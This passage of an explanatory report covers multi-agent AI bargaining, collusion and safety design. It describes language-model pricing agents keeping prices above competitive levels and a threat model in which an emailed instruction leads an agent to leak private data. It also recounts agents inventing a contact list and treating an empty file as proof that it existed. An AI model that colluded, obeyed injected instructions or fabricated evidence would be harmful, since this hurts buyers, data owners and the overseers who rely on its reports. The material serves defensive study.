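| 0.9 | B gives in | B gives in | Makes the threat, and never has to carry it out |

When credibility c is 0.6, A expects to gain 0.5 × 20 = 10 from a B that gives in and to lose 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 on one that refuses, so the threat has an expected value of 7 to A. Raising credibility from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore creates damage. Raising it to 0.9 removes the damage, but A then takes the slot every time. The operator can avoid much of this problem by enforcing only commitments that both sides have signed.

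### Commitments that clash

Commitments can also lead to conflict between agents that don't want to harm each other. Suppose A and B have to divide 100, and each commits to demanding either 40 or 60 before it knows the other's choice. Each gets what it demands unless both demand 60, in which case neither gets anything.

If B demands 60 with probability q, A gets 40 by demanding 40 and 60(1 − q) on average by demanding 60. These are equal when

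40 = 60(1 − q), so q = 1/3.

The same is true for B. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each therefore demands 60 a third of the time, and 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of their meetings end in conflict. Each gets 40 on average, so together they lose 20 of the 100. About 11 of this comes from conflict, and the other 9 from meetings where both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

In two other equilibria, one agent demands 60 and the other 40. These waste nothing, but each agent prefers the one where it gets 60. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

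The risk of conflict depends on how far apart the possible demands are. If the agents can demand either 20 or 80, each demands 80 three quarters of the time, and 56% of meetings end in conflict. If they can demand only 45 or 55, about 3% do. An operator can reduce the risk by capping what each side may demand, without making either agent more skilful.

If A can commit first to demanding 60 and prove this to B, B's best reply is to demand 40. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. This is called a commitment race. Better commitment devices make winning the race more valuable, and if the agents commit at nearly the same time, both may bind themselves before either sees the other's commitment.

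### Why more intelligence may not be enough

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that even superintelligent agents could fail in this way. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that neither government wanted. He thinks superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have failed to resolve the crisis.

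There can be several acceptable settlements, as in the chains' dispute over the cold store, and even an intelligent agent may not know which one the other side will insist on. One agent may favour the settlement with the largest total gain while another favours the most equal one, and both principles are reasonable. An agent may also have good reason to refuse offers it considers unfair, since others can exploit an agent that accepts anything. If the two try to agree on a principle first, they face the same bargaining problem again, because each principle favours one of them. They may also start with different beliefs about each other, so that one thinks its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

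People's ideas of fairness differ between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Torges cites a study in which average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48% of the money, while in 15 small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. If upbringing shapes what people consider fair, training may do the same for AI systems. Some evidence suggests that people cooperate less across cultures, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could also explain the lower cooperation.

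The argument shows that conflict remains possible at any level of intelligence, but not that it is common. The language models in Liang and Xu's negotiations reached agreement almost every time. But those were routine trades between models that had not committed to a demand, whereas Torges worries mainly about high stakes and irreversible commitments. Tests between copies of one model may also understate the risk, since the copies probably share an idea of what is fair.

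Torges thinks developers are better placed to solve this problem than the systems they build. Developers know less about which settlement would favour them, so they have more reason to accept any arrangement that avoids conflict. They could train their systems to be compatible or build a single system together. By the same reasoning, the lorry operator should set a rule for sharing gains before the season starts, when no chain yet knows whether it will benefit.

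### Fallbacks for clashing demands

Agents can also commit to a fallback. Clifton suggests that if their first commitments clash, they could move to a second round of bargaining, then a third if necessary. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda describes an agent that commits to fight only if the other side refuses a particular split. In the 40-or-60 game, each agent expects 40, so any split that gives each of them more than 40 is better for both. For this to work, the agents must be able to make credible conditional commitments and must choose the same split. According to the agenda, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer fails if the agents use different bargaining rules or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

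A fallback can also encourage agents to demand more. Suppose A and B agree that if both demand 60, each will get 30 instead of nothing. Demanding 60 is now less risky, and the two demands are equally good when

40 = 60(1 − q) + 30q, so q = 2/3.

The agents now clash in four out of nine meetings, and each still gets only 40 on average. The fallback has made conflict less damaging but more frequent, so neither agent gains.

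Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to avoid this kind of difficulty. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true however the parties would have played the original game, so they don't have to agree on what would have happened. One way to do this is to replace the game with one that has the same incentives and better payoffs.

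*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The players choose "dare" or "swerve" as usual, but have agreed in advance to carry out different actions and payments depending on their choices.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
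| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This halves the differences between payoffs, so the players' incentives stay the same. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each dares one sixth of the time in both games. They clash just as often, but each loses 2 instead of 9 when they do.

The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede on its own, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces a larger total, which the two can share through a payment. If both dare, they draw lots to decide whether they clash or both swerve.

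The 40-or-60 game has no spare value of this kind, because a 60–40 split already uses the whole 100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a contract with an outside party can help in such cases. Suppose when both chains demand 60, they divide the 100 peacefully, keeping 30 each and paying 40 to an insurer. When only one demands 60, the insurer pays the other 10, bringing it to 50. When both demand 40, they get 50 each. Each chain still demands 60 a third of the time, but now gets 50 on average instead of 40, and the insurer breaks even. However, the chains could cheat the insurer by secretly agreeing never to both demand 60.

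These schemes assume that the parties can make binding joint commitments and that they will play the new game the same way as the old one. The second assumption is doubtful for current language models, whose behaviour can change when only the wording of a task changes.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the fallback into programs that respond to each other's code. If their default demands would clash, they renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both. This improves the result for any given pair of default programs, but it does not by itself stop their owners from choosing programs that make bolder demands once clashes do less harm.

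### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement that makes threats less harmful. Suppose B tells its agent to treat A burning 10 and A spending 10 on advertisements against B as equally bad. A can then threaten to burn the money instead of advertising. B's agent gives in to this threat as often as it would have given in to the original one, so A loses nothing by switching. If B's agent refuses, A burns its own money and B is unharmed.

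For this to work, A has to believe that B's agent cares about the burnt money, and burning it must not cost A more than the advertisements would. If both threats work equally well, A has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. B could give A a reason by making its agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertisements, but B would then face more damage from a threatener that hadn't understood the arrangement. A surrogate goal also doesn't stop extortion, because A still gets the delivery slot whenever B's agent gives in.

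In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used 101 threat scenarios to test ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. Simply instructing the model worked poorly, but training it on examples worked well, and so did a three-step method with a separate conversation for each step. The first step checks whether the threat is to burn money, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third decides how to respond. Separate conversations are useful because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be more willing to refuse.

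The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. These tests used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and measured how the target responds to a threat, but not whether a threatener would believe the target had the surrogate goal.

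### Prices above the competitive level

Agents can collude on prices without a contract, a message or much intelligence. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level. Each program kept a table of the estimated profit from each price, given both sellers' prices in the previous period, and updated it by trial and error.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models set prices in a similar market. Each unit cost $1 to make. Competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't send messages. When instructed to value future profits, two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model settled at about $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. When only immediate profit counted,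 they charged $1.47. Two copies of GPT-5-mini reached $2.31, 57% above the competitive price and so high that they would have earned more by charging less.

A cap on intelligence would probably not have prevented this. Calvano and colleagues' programs were far simpler than any language model. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of the DeepSeek models with a 14-billion-parameter version, the pair took more than twice as long to settle, but the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and they still charged 21% above the competitive price.

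Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also ran two GPT-5.6 Terra agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The agents charged the maximum allowed price almost every period and split the profit equally. With reasoning on, the price was slightly lower, but one agent took 96% of the profit. These were single runs, so they are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, but they do show that a model can keep prices high without it. Most of the simple learning programs they tested ended up near the competitive price, but two copies of UCB, a method that favours options that have done well or have rarely been tried, stayed near the maximum.

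Limits on information look more promising, because an agent can't punish a rival's price cut if it doesn't notice it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last if the chance of meeting again is at least one half, assuming that agents always detect cheating. If they detect it only with probability r, the formula in Keppo and colleagues' model raises this minimum to

1 / (1 + r).

For collusion to hold, the chance of meeting again has to be at least two thirds if agents notice half of all cheating, and at least 91% if they notice a tenth. The same calculation applies to honest cooperation, so hiding too much from the agents would also undermine agreements that the operator wants to keep.

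When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of the two DeepSeek agents, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 57% to 42%. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices from both agents roughly halved the excess in prices, as did giving the agents summaries of the market's history instead of the full record. Combining the two changes reduced the excess further.

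Hiding prices doesn't always keep them competitive, though. In one of Bichler and colleagues' markets, the highest allowed price was 0.36 and competition would have kept prices at or below about 0.13. An agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival often kept its price high. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with almost 0.36 when both agents could see each other's prices. Each result again comes from a single run.

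The operator could publish only the chains' total purchases. Yao and colleagues found that groups of agents stopped cooperating and behaved erratically when they could see only the total, although it was all they needed to work out the price. With two chains this would achieve little, since each could subtract its own purchases to find the other's, but with four it is harder to work out what each of the others bought. Governments have also begun to limit information. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targets the use of competitors' private data.

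A ban on messages would have made no difference in these experiments, because the agents had no way to send any. It could still prevent more explicit deals between agents that can talk. Telling agents not to collude brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost in Keppo and colleagues' tests, but Garra (2026) found in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that a warning only partly reduced the prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1. Making the agents' profits reflect expected legal damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller that set prices at random reduced them even more.

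More competitors don't guarantee lower prices. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents charged 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, four agents settled at the maximum price. Mixing different kinds of software may keep prices down, since prices were only 2 to 8% above the competitive level when a language model competed against a simple learning program.

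The lorry operator can hide much of the chains' information from one another and still let them share lorries. Their agents need to know about loads, destinations and departure times, but not what the other chains pay for strawberries. Before introducing a new bargaining tool, the operator should simulate purchases with and without it and compare what the farms earn. It should repeat this with the mix of agents the chains actually use, because Bichler and colleagues found that the same model could compete in one set-up and keep prices high in another.

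## Limiting memory and reasoning

An operator can limit what an agent sees, for example by hiding a rival's prices. It can also limit how much of the past the agent remembers, how long it reasons before it acts, and how far ahead it plans. Game theorists showed in the 1980s that limits of this kind can sometimes lead players to cooperate, even though an agent needs memory to return a favour and foresight to care about being repaid. Some language models also cooperate more when they remember less, though for a different reason.

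### Losing count of the rounds

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma for ten days. Because both know which day is the last, they defect every day. Each gets 10 in total, but would have got 20 if both had cooperated every day.

Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first day and then copying A's previous move. If A defects before day ten, it gains 1 that day but loses 2 the next day, when B defects in return. If A defects on day ten, it gains 1 and loses nothing, because no day follows. So the only plan better for A than cooperating throughout is to cooperate for nine days and defect on the tenth, for a total of 21.

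To carry out this plan, A has to know when it is day ten. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, studied players that may be unable to do this. He modelled each player as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the machine's next state depends on its current state and the other player's move. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

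Suppose A's machine has only nine states. It can't save its defection for day ten, for the following reasons:

1. As long as A cooperates, B cooperates too, so A's machine gets the same input every day.
2. With the same input every day, each state always leads to the same next state.
3. Ten days are more than nine states, so the machine must return to a state it has already been in. From then on it goes round a loop.
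4. Its state on day ten is therefore one that it was in on some earlier day.
5. It cooperated on that earlier day, so it also cooperates on day ten.

A could still defect on day ten if it also defected earlier, but then it would lose at least as much as it gained. If B's machine has the same limit, neither player can do better than tit-for-tat, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In general, each machine must have at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds, according to the University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity*.

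Neyman's own theorem goes further and allows machines that could easily count the rounds. Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the result for any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds. If both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For 1,000 rounds and k = 2, the upper limit would be a million states, a thousand times as many as a machine needs to count the rounds.

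The solution is to make the players use their extra states for another task. The Illinois slides sketch a version in which each player opens with its own sequence of moves, which serves as a business card. The players then cooperate, but from time to time each has to repeat a combination of the two cards from memory, and any mistake leads to permanent defection. Remembering the cards leaves a machine with too few states to count the rounds as well.

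*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such elaborate patterns collapse if there is any noise, since one misread move looks like cheating. The limit must also be tight enough to affect play. Neyman's survey shows that if the number of states allowed grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the players defect as they would without a limit.

The theorem doesn't give an operator a practical limit to set on language models. Ten binary digits are enough to count 1,000 rounds, and a purchasing agent needs a calendar to do its job. An operator can get much the same effect by not telling the agents which day is the last. In theory, the limit helps because it removes one harmful ability, timing a defection so that nobody can respond to it.

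In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) set no fixed limit on memory but assumed that players want the highest average payoff and, among machines that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. He found that cooperation between two tit-for-tat machines then fails, even if the game never ends. Because both machines always cooperate, they never use their defecting state, and each player can save a state by removing it. The other player can then exploit the simpler machine, which can't punish defection. An operator who charges agents for memory might therefore encourage them to drop the threats that sustain cooperation.

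### What happens when language models remember more

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds language models could see: the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. They tested seven open models in the four social dilemmas that CoopEval uses. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The models were told to maximise their long-run payoff, and wrote out their reasoning before each move.

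Without memory, no model cooperated more than 15% of the time in the trust game, and six of the seven cooperated 11% of the time or less in the public goods game.

A little memory usually increased cooperation a great deal, but more memory often undid the improvement. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other 10, it stayed at 90% or higher once the models could see two rounds. The table shows some of the results as percentages of cooperative moves.

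| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1 | 0 | 51 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26 | 98 | 89 | 50 | 62 | 8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, traveller's dilemma | 35 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
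| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% to 21%, its average payoff per round fell from 1.89 to 1.14 on the scale used in the supermarket example, where full cooperation gives 2 and no cooperation gives 1. The actual payoffs in the game are 100 times larger.

The count of 18 includes some small declines, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game. The effect of memory length also varied by model and game. GPT-OSS-120B did best in the trust game with three to five rounds of history, but in the prisoner's dilemma it always cooperated if it could see at least one round. Llama-4-Scout almost never cooperated in the traveller's dilemma with one round but nearly always did with two.

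### Why a long record hurts

One explanation is that a long record keeps agents reacting to old defections. If an agent defects once and its partner retaliates, both moves stay in their prompts for the next 80 rounds. If the prompts show only the last two rounds, those moves soon drop out and either agent can try cooperating again. But a long prompt might also confuse a model, whatever it contains.

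Liu and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the record at 80 rounds and changing its contents. In the trust game, they replaced all but the two most recent rounds with false records of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 7% to 97%, Llama-4-Scout's from 2% to 88%, and Gemma's from about 10% to 84%. GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 3% to 36%, and Mistral's from 35% to 45%. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, most of the improvement disappeared. So the problem is mainly the record's contents rather than its length.

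The false histories raised cooperation by more than forgetting alone would. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 51% of the time with a true record of two rounds, compared with 97% when 78 rounds of invented goodwill preceded them. An operator who added false histories would be deceiving the agents about their partners, and a dishonest partner could take advantage of it. Deleting old disputes is more defensible, but the models that benefited most from false histories would probably gain less from it.

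Liu and colleagues also told the models to give only their move, without reasoning first. In the most striking cases, when the models could see 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7% to 100%, and Qwen's in the traveller's dilemma rose from 8% to 85%. Averaged over all 28 combinations, the models cooperated 60% of the time without written reasoning and 50% with it. Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53% to zero without reasoning.

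Some of the extra cooperation was also indiscriminate. Without written reasoning, five of the seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma even when they had no memory. This worked well because their partners were copies of themselves that also cooperated. A player like this would get 0 every round against an agent that always defects.

### Training a model to look ahead

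Training a model to reason about the future was another remedy. Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning and found that models that kept cooperating despite a long record wrote more about the future, for example reputation and mutual benefit. To test whether this kind of reasoning matters, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of it, all from the public goods game. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model when its memory is limited to two rounds. Each figure is again the percentage of cooperative moves.

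| Game | Untrained, 80 rounds visible | Untrained, 2 rounds visible | Trained, 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 | 97 | 100 |
| Public goods | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 17 | 25 | 96 |
| Trust game | 35 | 38 | 100 |

Training raised cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points when the model could see the full record, and it worked in three games that the model had not trained on. Capping the record at two rounds raised cooperation by 3 to 25 points. A one-round cap would have matched training in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but would have done worse than the two-round cap in the other two games. For this model, at least, training increased cooperation more than limiting memory did.

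The model may have learned to reason better about the future, or it may only have become more willing to cooperate. Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their style of reasoning rather than for the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation anyway. The model also played only copies of itself, so an agent that cooperated with everyone, including defectors, would have scored just as well. Testing the model against a persistent defector would help to distinguish better reasoning from greater willingness to cooperate.

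The results were also less reliable at some memory lengths. In the traveller's dilemma, 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into defection when the trained model could see 5, 20 or 40 rounds. Training barely changed the model's scores on general tests of maths, knowledge and coding, but this is weak evidence that it kept its coding ability, because the untrained model solved only 2% of the problems on one of the two coding tests. Liu and colleagues present the training as a test of their explanation rather than as a ready solution.

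Limiting foresight would have the opposite effect. It can prevent collusion, as it did among Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents, but agents that care only about today's orders also have no reason to keep an honest agreement over lorry space.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Two studies from 2025 seemed to make a strong case for limiting reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first asked GPT-4o to play one round of a four-player public goods game in which the pot doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately and in 33 of 100 when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

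GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and they may not have been neutral. In one trial, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so a model following it was told to look after itself as well as to think longer.

Li and Shirado then compared pairs of models from four companies, where one model in each pair reasons before answering and the other doesn't. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round.

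| Models without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the difference was large for OpenAI's and Google's models and small for Anthropic's. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning. In a single-round game, a player maximizing its own payoff should defect, so the reasoning models may have understood the game better.

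Repeated games are a fairer test because a player that defects can lose future gains. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. The choice of model is therefore also a social dilemma, because each user would prefer o1 but all of them would be better off if nobody used it.

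However, Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, whereas Liu and colleagues told theirs that another round was 99% likely. An agent needs this kind of information to work out that cooperating will benefit it.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the receiver one. A punishment also cost one token, but took three from its target.

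The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini at 5.4, o1-preview at 9.2, and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. The models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

The o3-mini results are more useful, because they compare one model at three levels of reasoning effort.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
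|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Agents contributed more when they reasoned more, although the comparison between models suggests the opposite. But they earned less, probably because they punished each other more, and each punishment destroyed four tokens in total. At high effort, they earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. The high setting was tested in a single run, so the trend is uncertain. The result still shows why an operator should measure what agents earn as well as how often they cooperate.

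Later results weaken the case for limiting reasoning. In CoopEval, recent models nearly always defected in single games, whether or not they reasoned first. Newer models may have learned in training to defect without the written reasoning that led GPT-4o to do so. If so, switching off their reasoning will not make them as generous as GPT-4o was without it. It could also make them worse at recognising a good contract or an offer of help, which the other remedies depend on.

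### When only one agent has a limit

The lorry operator may be able to limit only some of the agents. In theory, cooperation can still be an equilibrium in a long game if only the smaller machine has a limit, as Neyman's survey shows.

For example, suppose that in the ten-day game A's machine has seven states and plays tit-for-tat, while B has no limit. B cooperates for nine days unless A defects, and defects on day ten whatever happens. A gets 2 a day for nine days and 0 on the last, for a total of 18, and B gets 21. A would like to defect before B does, but a seven-state machine that hasn't defected by day seven never will while B keeps cooperating. If it defects on day seven, it gets six days of 2, one of 3 and three of 1, which is also 18. So neither player has a reason to change its plan.

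A earns less than B, but both earn far more than the 10 they would get if neither had a limit. This requires B to know about A's limit. If B thinks A can count to ten, it will expect A to defect and will defect first.

This differs from removing the "urgent" button from A alone, which leaves A with nothing while B takes 3. In the ten-day game, A can still punish B for defecting early. A limit on one agent is much safer if it leaves that agent able to retaliate.

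The experiments with language models are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues paired an agent that could see two past rounds with a copy that could see 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models they tested. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, it cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%.

In the public goods game, one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies. The short-memory copy contributed 38% of the time, while the others contributed 5%. At those rates, it earned about 0.86 points a round and the other two earned about 1.19 each. Each would have earned 1 if nobody had ever contributed. Its short memory made it forgiving, which raised its partners' earnings and lowered its own.

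This didn't happen with every model. Llama-4-Scout groups with one or two long-memory members contributed about 90% of the time, slightly more than groups with only short-memory members. Llama-3.3-70B groups contributed almost every time, whatever the mix of memory lengths.

### Choosing a limit

The lorry operator should first decide what the limit covers. A chain's agent needs years of sales records to predict demand for strawberries, but it may not need a record of which chain made a false claim of urgency in March. The operator can limit only the agent's record of the other chains' behaviour. It could also let an agent reason without limit about what to order but require a simple rule for deciding whether an order is urgent.

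It should then test several memory lengths, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 20 and 80 rounds, each with low and high reasoning effort, because written reasoning changes how some models use a long record. Each run has to last several times as long as the longest memory. In a ten-round test, agents with 20-round and 80-round memories see the same history, so the test can't show any difference between them.

Each setting again needs several runs, because results can vary widely between them. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-4-Scout contributed 46% of the time on average in the public goods game, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs. Choosing a memory length from a range that works well is also safer than picking a single high score, which a small change in the prompt might easily remove. Without written reasoning, Gemma contributed 79% of the time in the same game when it could see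 three rounds, and never contributed at any other length.

Liu and colleagues ran general tests only on the model they had trained, without limiting its memory, so their results don't show how much a memory limit would impair ordinary work. The operator has to measure this on its own tasks, for example by comparing spoiled stock, empty shelves and late deliveries with and without the limit. If a two-round memory raises an agent's payoff from 1.14 to 1.89, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B, the limit is worth having as long as it lowers the payoff from other work by less than 0.75 per round.

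Each limited agent should also play against agents without a limit and against one that always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that protects itself scores close to 1 point per round against a constant defector. If a limited agent scores much less, the operator should loosen the limit or add a penalty for defecting before deploying the agent.

A short memory can be enough for collusion, as it was for Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, so the operator should also check what the farms earn.

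Finally, the operator has to be able to enforce the limit. It can make the booking system show only the last two rounds, but it can't stop a chain from keeping a longer log and giving that to its agent. It also can't easily tell how long another firm's agent reasons. A chain whose agent gains from a longer memory has an incentive to provide one, so limits on memory and reasoning suit agents that the operator runs itself or that an auditor can inspect.

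## Limiting roles, permissions and connections

The lorry operator can't easily tell what another firm's agent remembers or how long it reasons, but it can refuse the agent's requests. If an agent has no permission to see a price or send a message, the operator's software can block the attempt, whatever reasoning led to it. Limits on permissions and connections are therefore easier to enforce than limits on memory. Deciding which agent should have which permissions is hard, because most of the permissions an agent could use to do harm are ones it also needs for ordinary work.

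### Dividing up what a harm needs

Hyland and colleagues start with two lists, one of the capabilities the task requires and one of the capabilities a particular harm requires. The designer then divides the task's capabilities among several agents so that no single agent has everything the harm requires, and adds a check wherever information or a request passes between agents.

Their main example is a leak of private data, which requires an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content such as strangers' emails, and communicate with the outside world. A stranger could email the agent instructions to send them the private data, and the agent might obey. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack.

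Chain A's purchasing agent needs all three to do its job. It knows the highest prices A will pay, reads emails from farms, and sends out orders. A could replace it with three agents:

| Agent | Sees A's private records | Reads farms' emails | Sends messages out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | Yes | No |
| Planner | Yes | No | No |
| Sender | No | No | Yes |

The reader turns each email into a form listing the product, quantity, price and delivery date. The planner compares the forms with A's records and decides what to order. The sender places the order, but only with farms on an approved list. Software checks every form passed between agents. An email asking for A's highest price now gets no answer, because the only agent that reads it has no access to that price and the form has no field for the question.

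The forms matter as much as the division, because if the reader could forward whole emails, the planner would see untrusted content alongside private data. A coordinating agent that assigns work to the others could also undo the division if it could see everything and order any action. Hyland and colleagues would therefore limit the coordinator too, for example by letting it choose only which agent handles a request.

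Dividing an agent's capabilities works only against harms that require a combination of them. An agent can falsely claim urgency with only the permission to mark orders as urgent. Agents can keep the truce over farm prices just by noticing what rivals do and choosing their own bids, which is part of buying. Splitting A's agent into three would leave A with the same reasons to make false claims and keep the truce. To address these failures, the operator has to restrict the permission or information itself, or change what the agents gain.

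### Checks that share a blind spot

Suppose a harmful order has to pass two checks, and each check misses 10% of such orders. If the checks fail independently, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1% of harmful orders. If the second check misses exactly the same orders as the first, 10% get through and the second check is useless.

Two copies of one model will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of harmful orders are of a kind that the model never recognises, and the copies make independent mistakes on the rest. Since each copy misses 10% overall, its miss rate x on the other 95% satisfies

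0.05 + 0.95x = 0.1, so x ≈ 0.053.

Both copies then miss a fraction 0.05 + 0.95x² of harmful orders, or about 5.3%. A third copy would reduce this only to 5.0%, and no number of extra copies could bring it below 5%. With independent checks, adding a third would reduce the share missed from 1% to 0.1%.

Using different models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes, although the figure can't be used directly in the calculation, which needs the chance that the second model is wrong when the first one is. A different kind of check may be better, such as ordinary software that compares an order with a list of approved farms. It won't make a language model's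 mistakes, although it will miss anything the list doesn't cover.

Agents can also pick up mistakes from one another. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies didn't prevent this, because each agent relied on what the others had produced. A second check should therefore go back to the original source.

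### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A designer usually has a goal for the whole system but has to give each agent its own instructions and information. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence as the gap that this can create. If F₁ to Fₙ are the requirements for the individual agents and F* is the requirement for the whole system, emergence occurs when

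F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ all hold, but F* does not.

Testing each agent against its own requirement can't reveal this gap. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that, conversely, bad behaviour by one part doesn't always harm the whole system, so an assessor has to look at the effect on it.

The simplest case needs only two agents. One has capability u, the other has capability v, and a forbidden outcome requires both. Each agent is safe alone, but the pair is not. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this formally and admits that the example is deliberately minimal. The accompanying procedure for checking a group of agents is more useful:

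1. List everything the agents can do.
2. Add whatever those capabilities make possible in combination.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.
4. Check whether the list contains a forbidden outcome.

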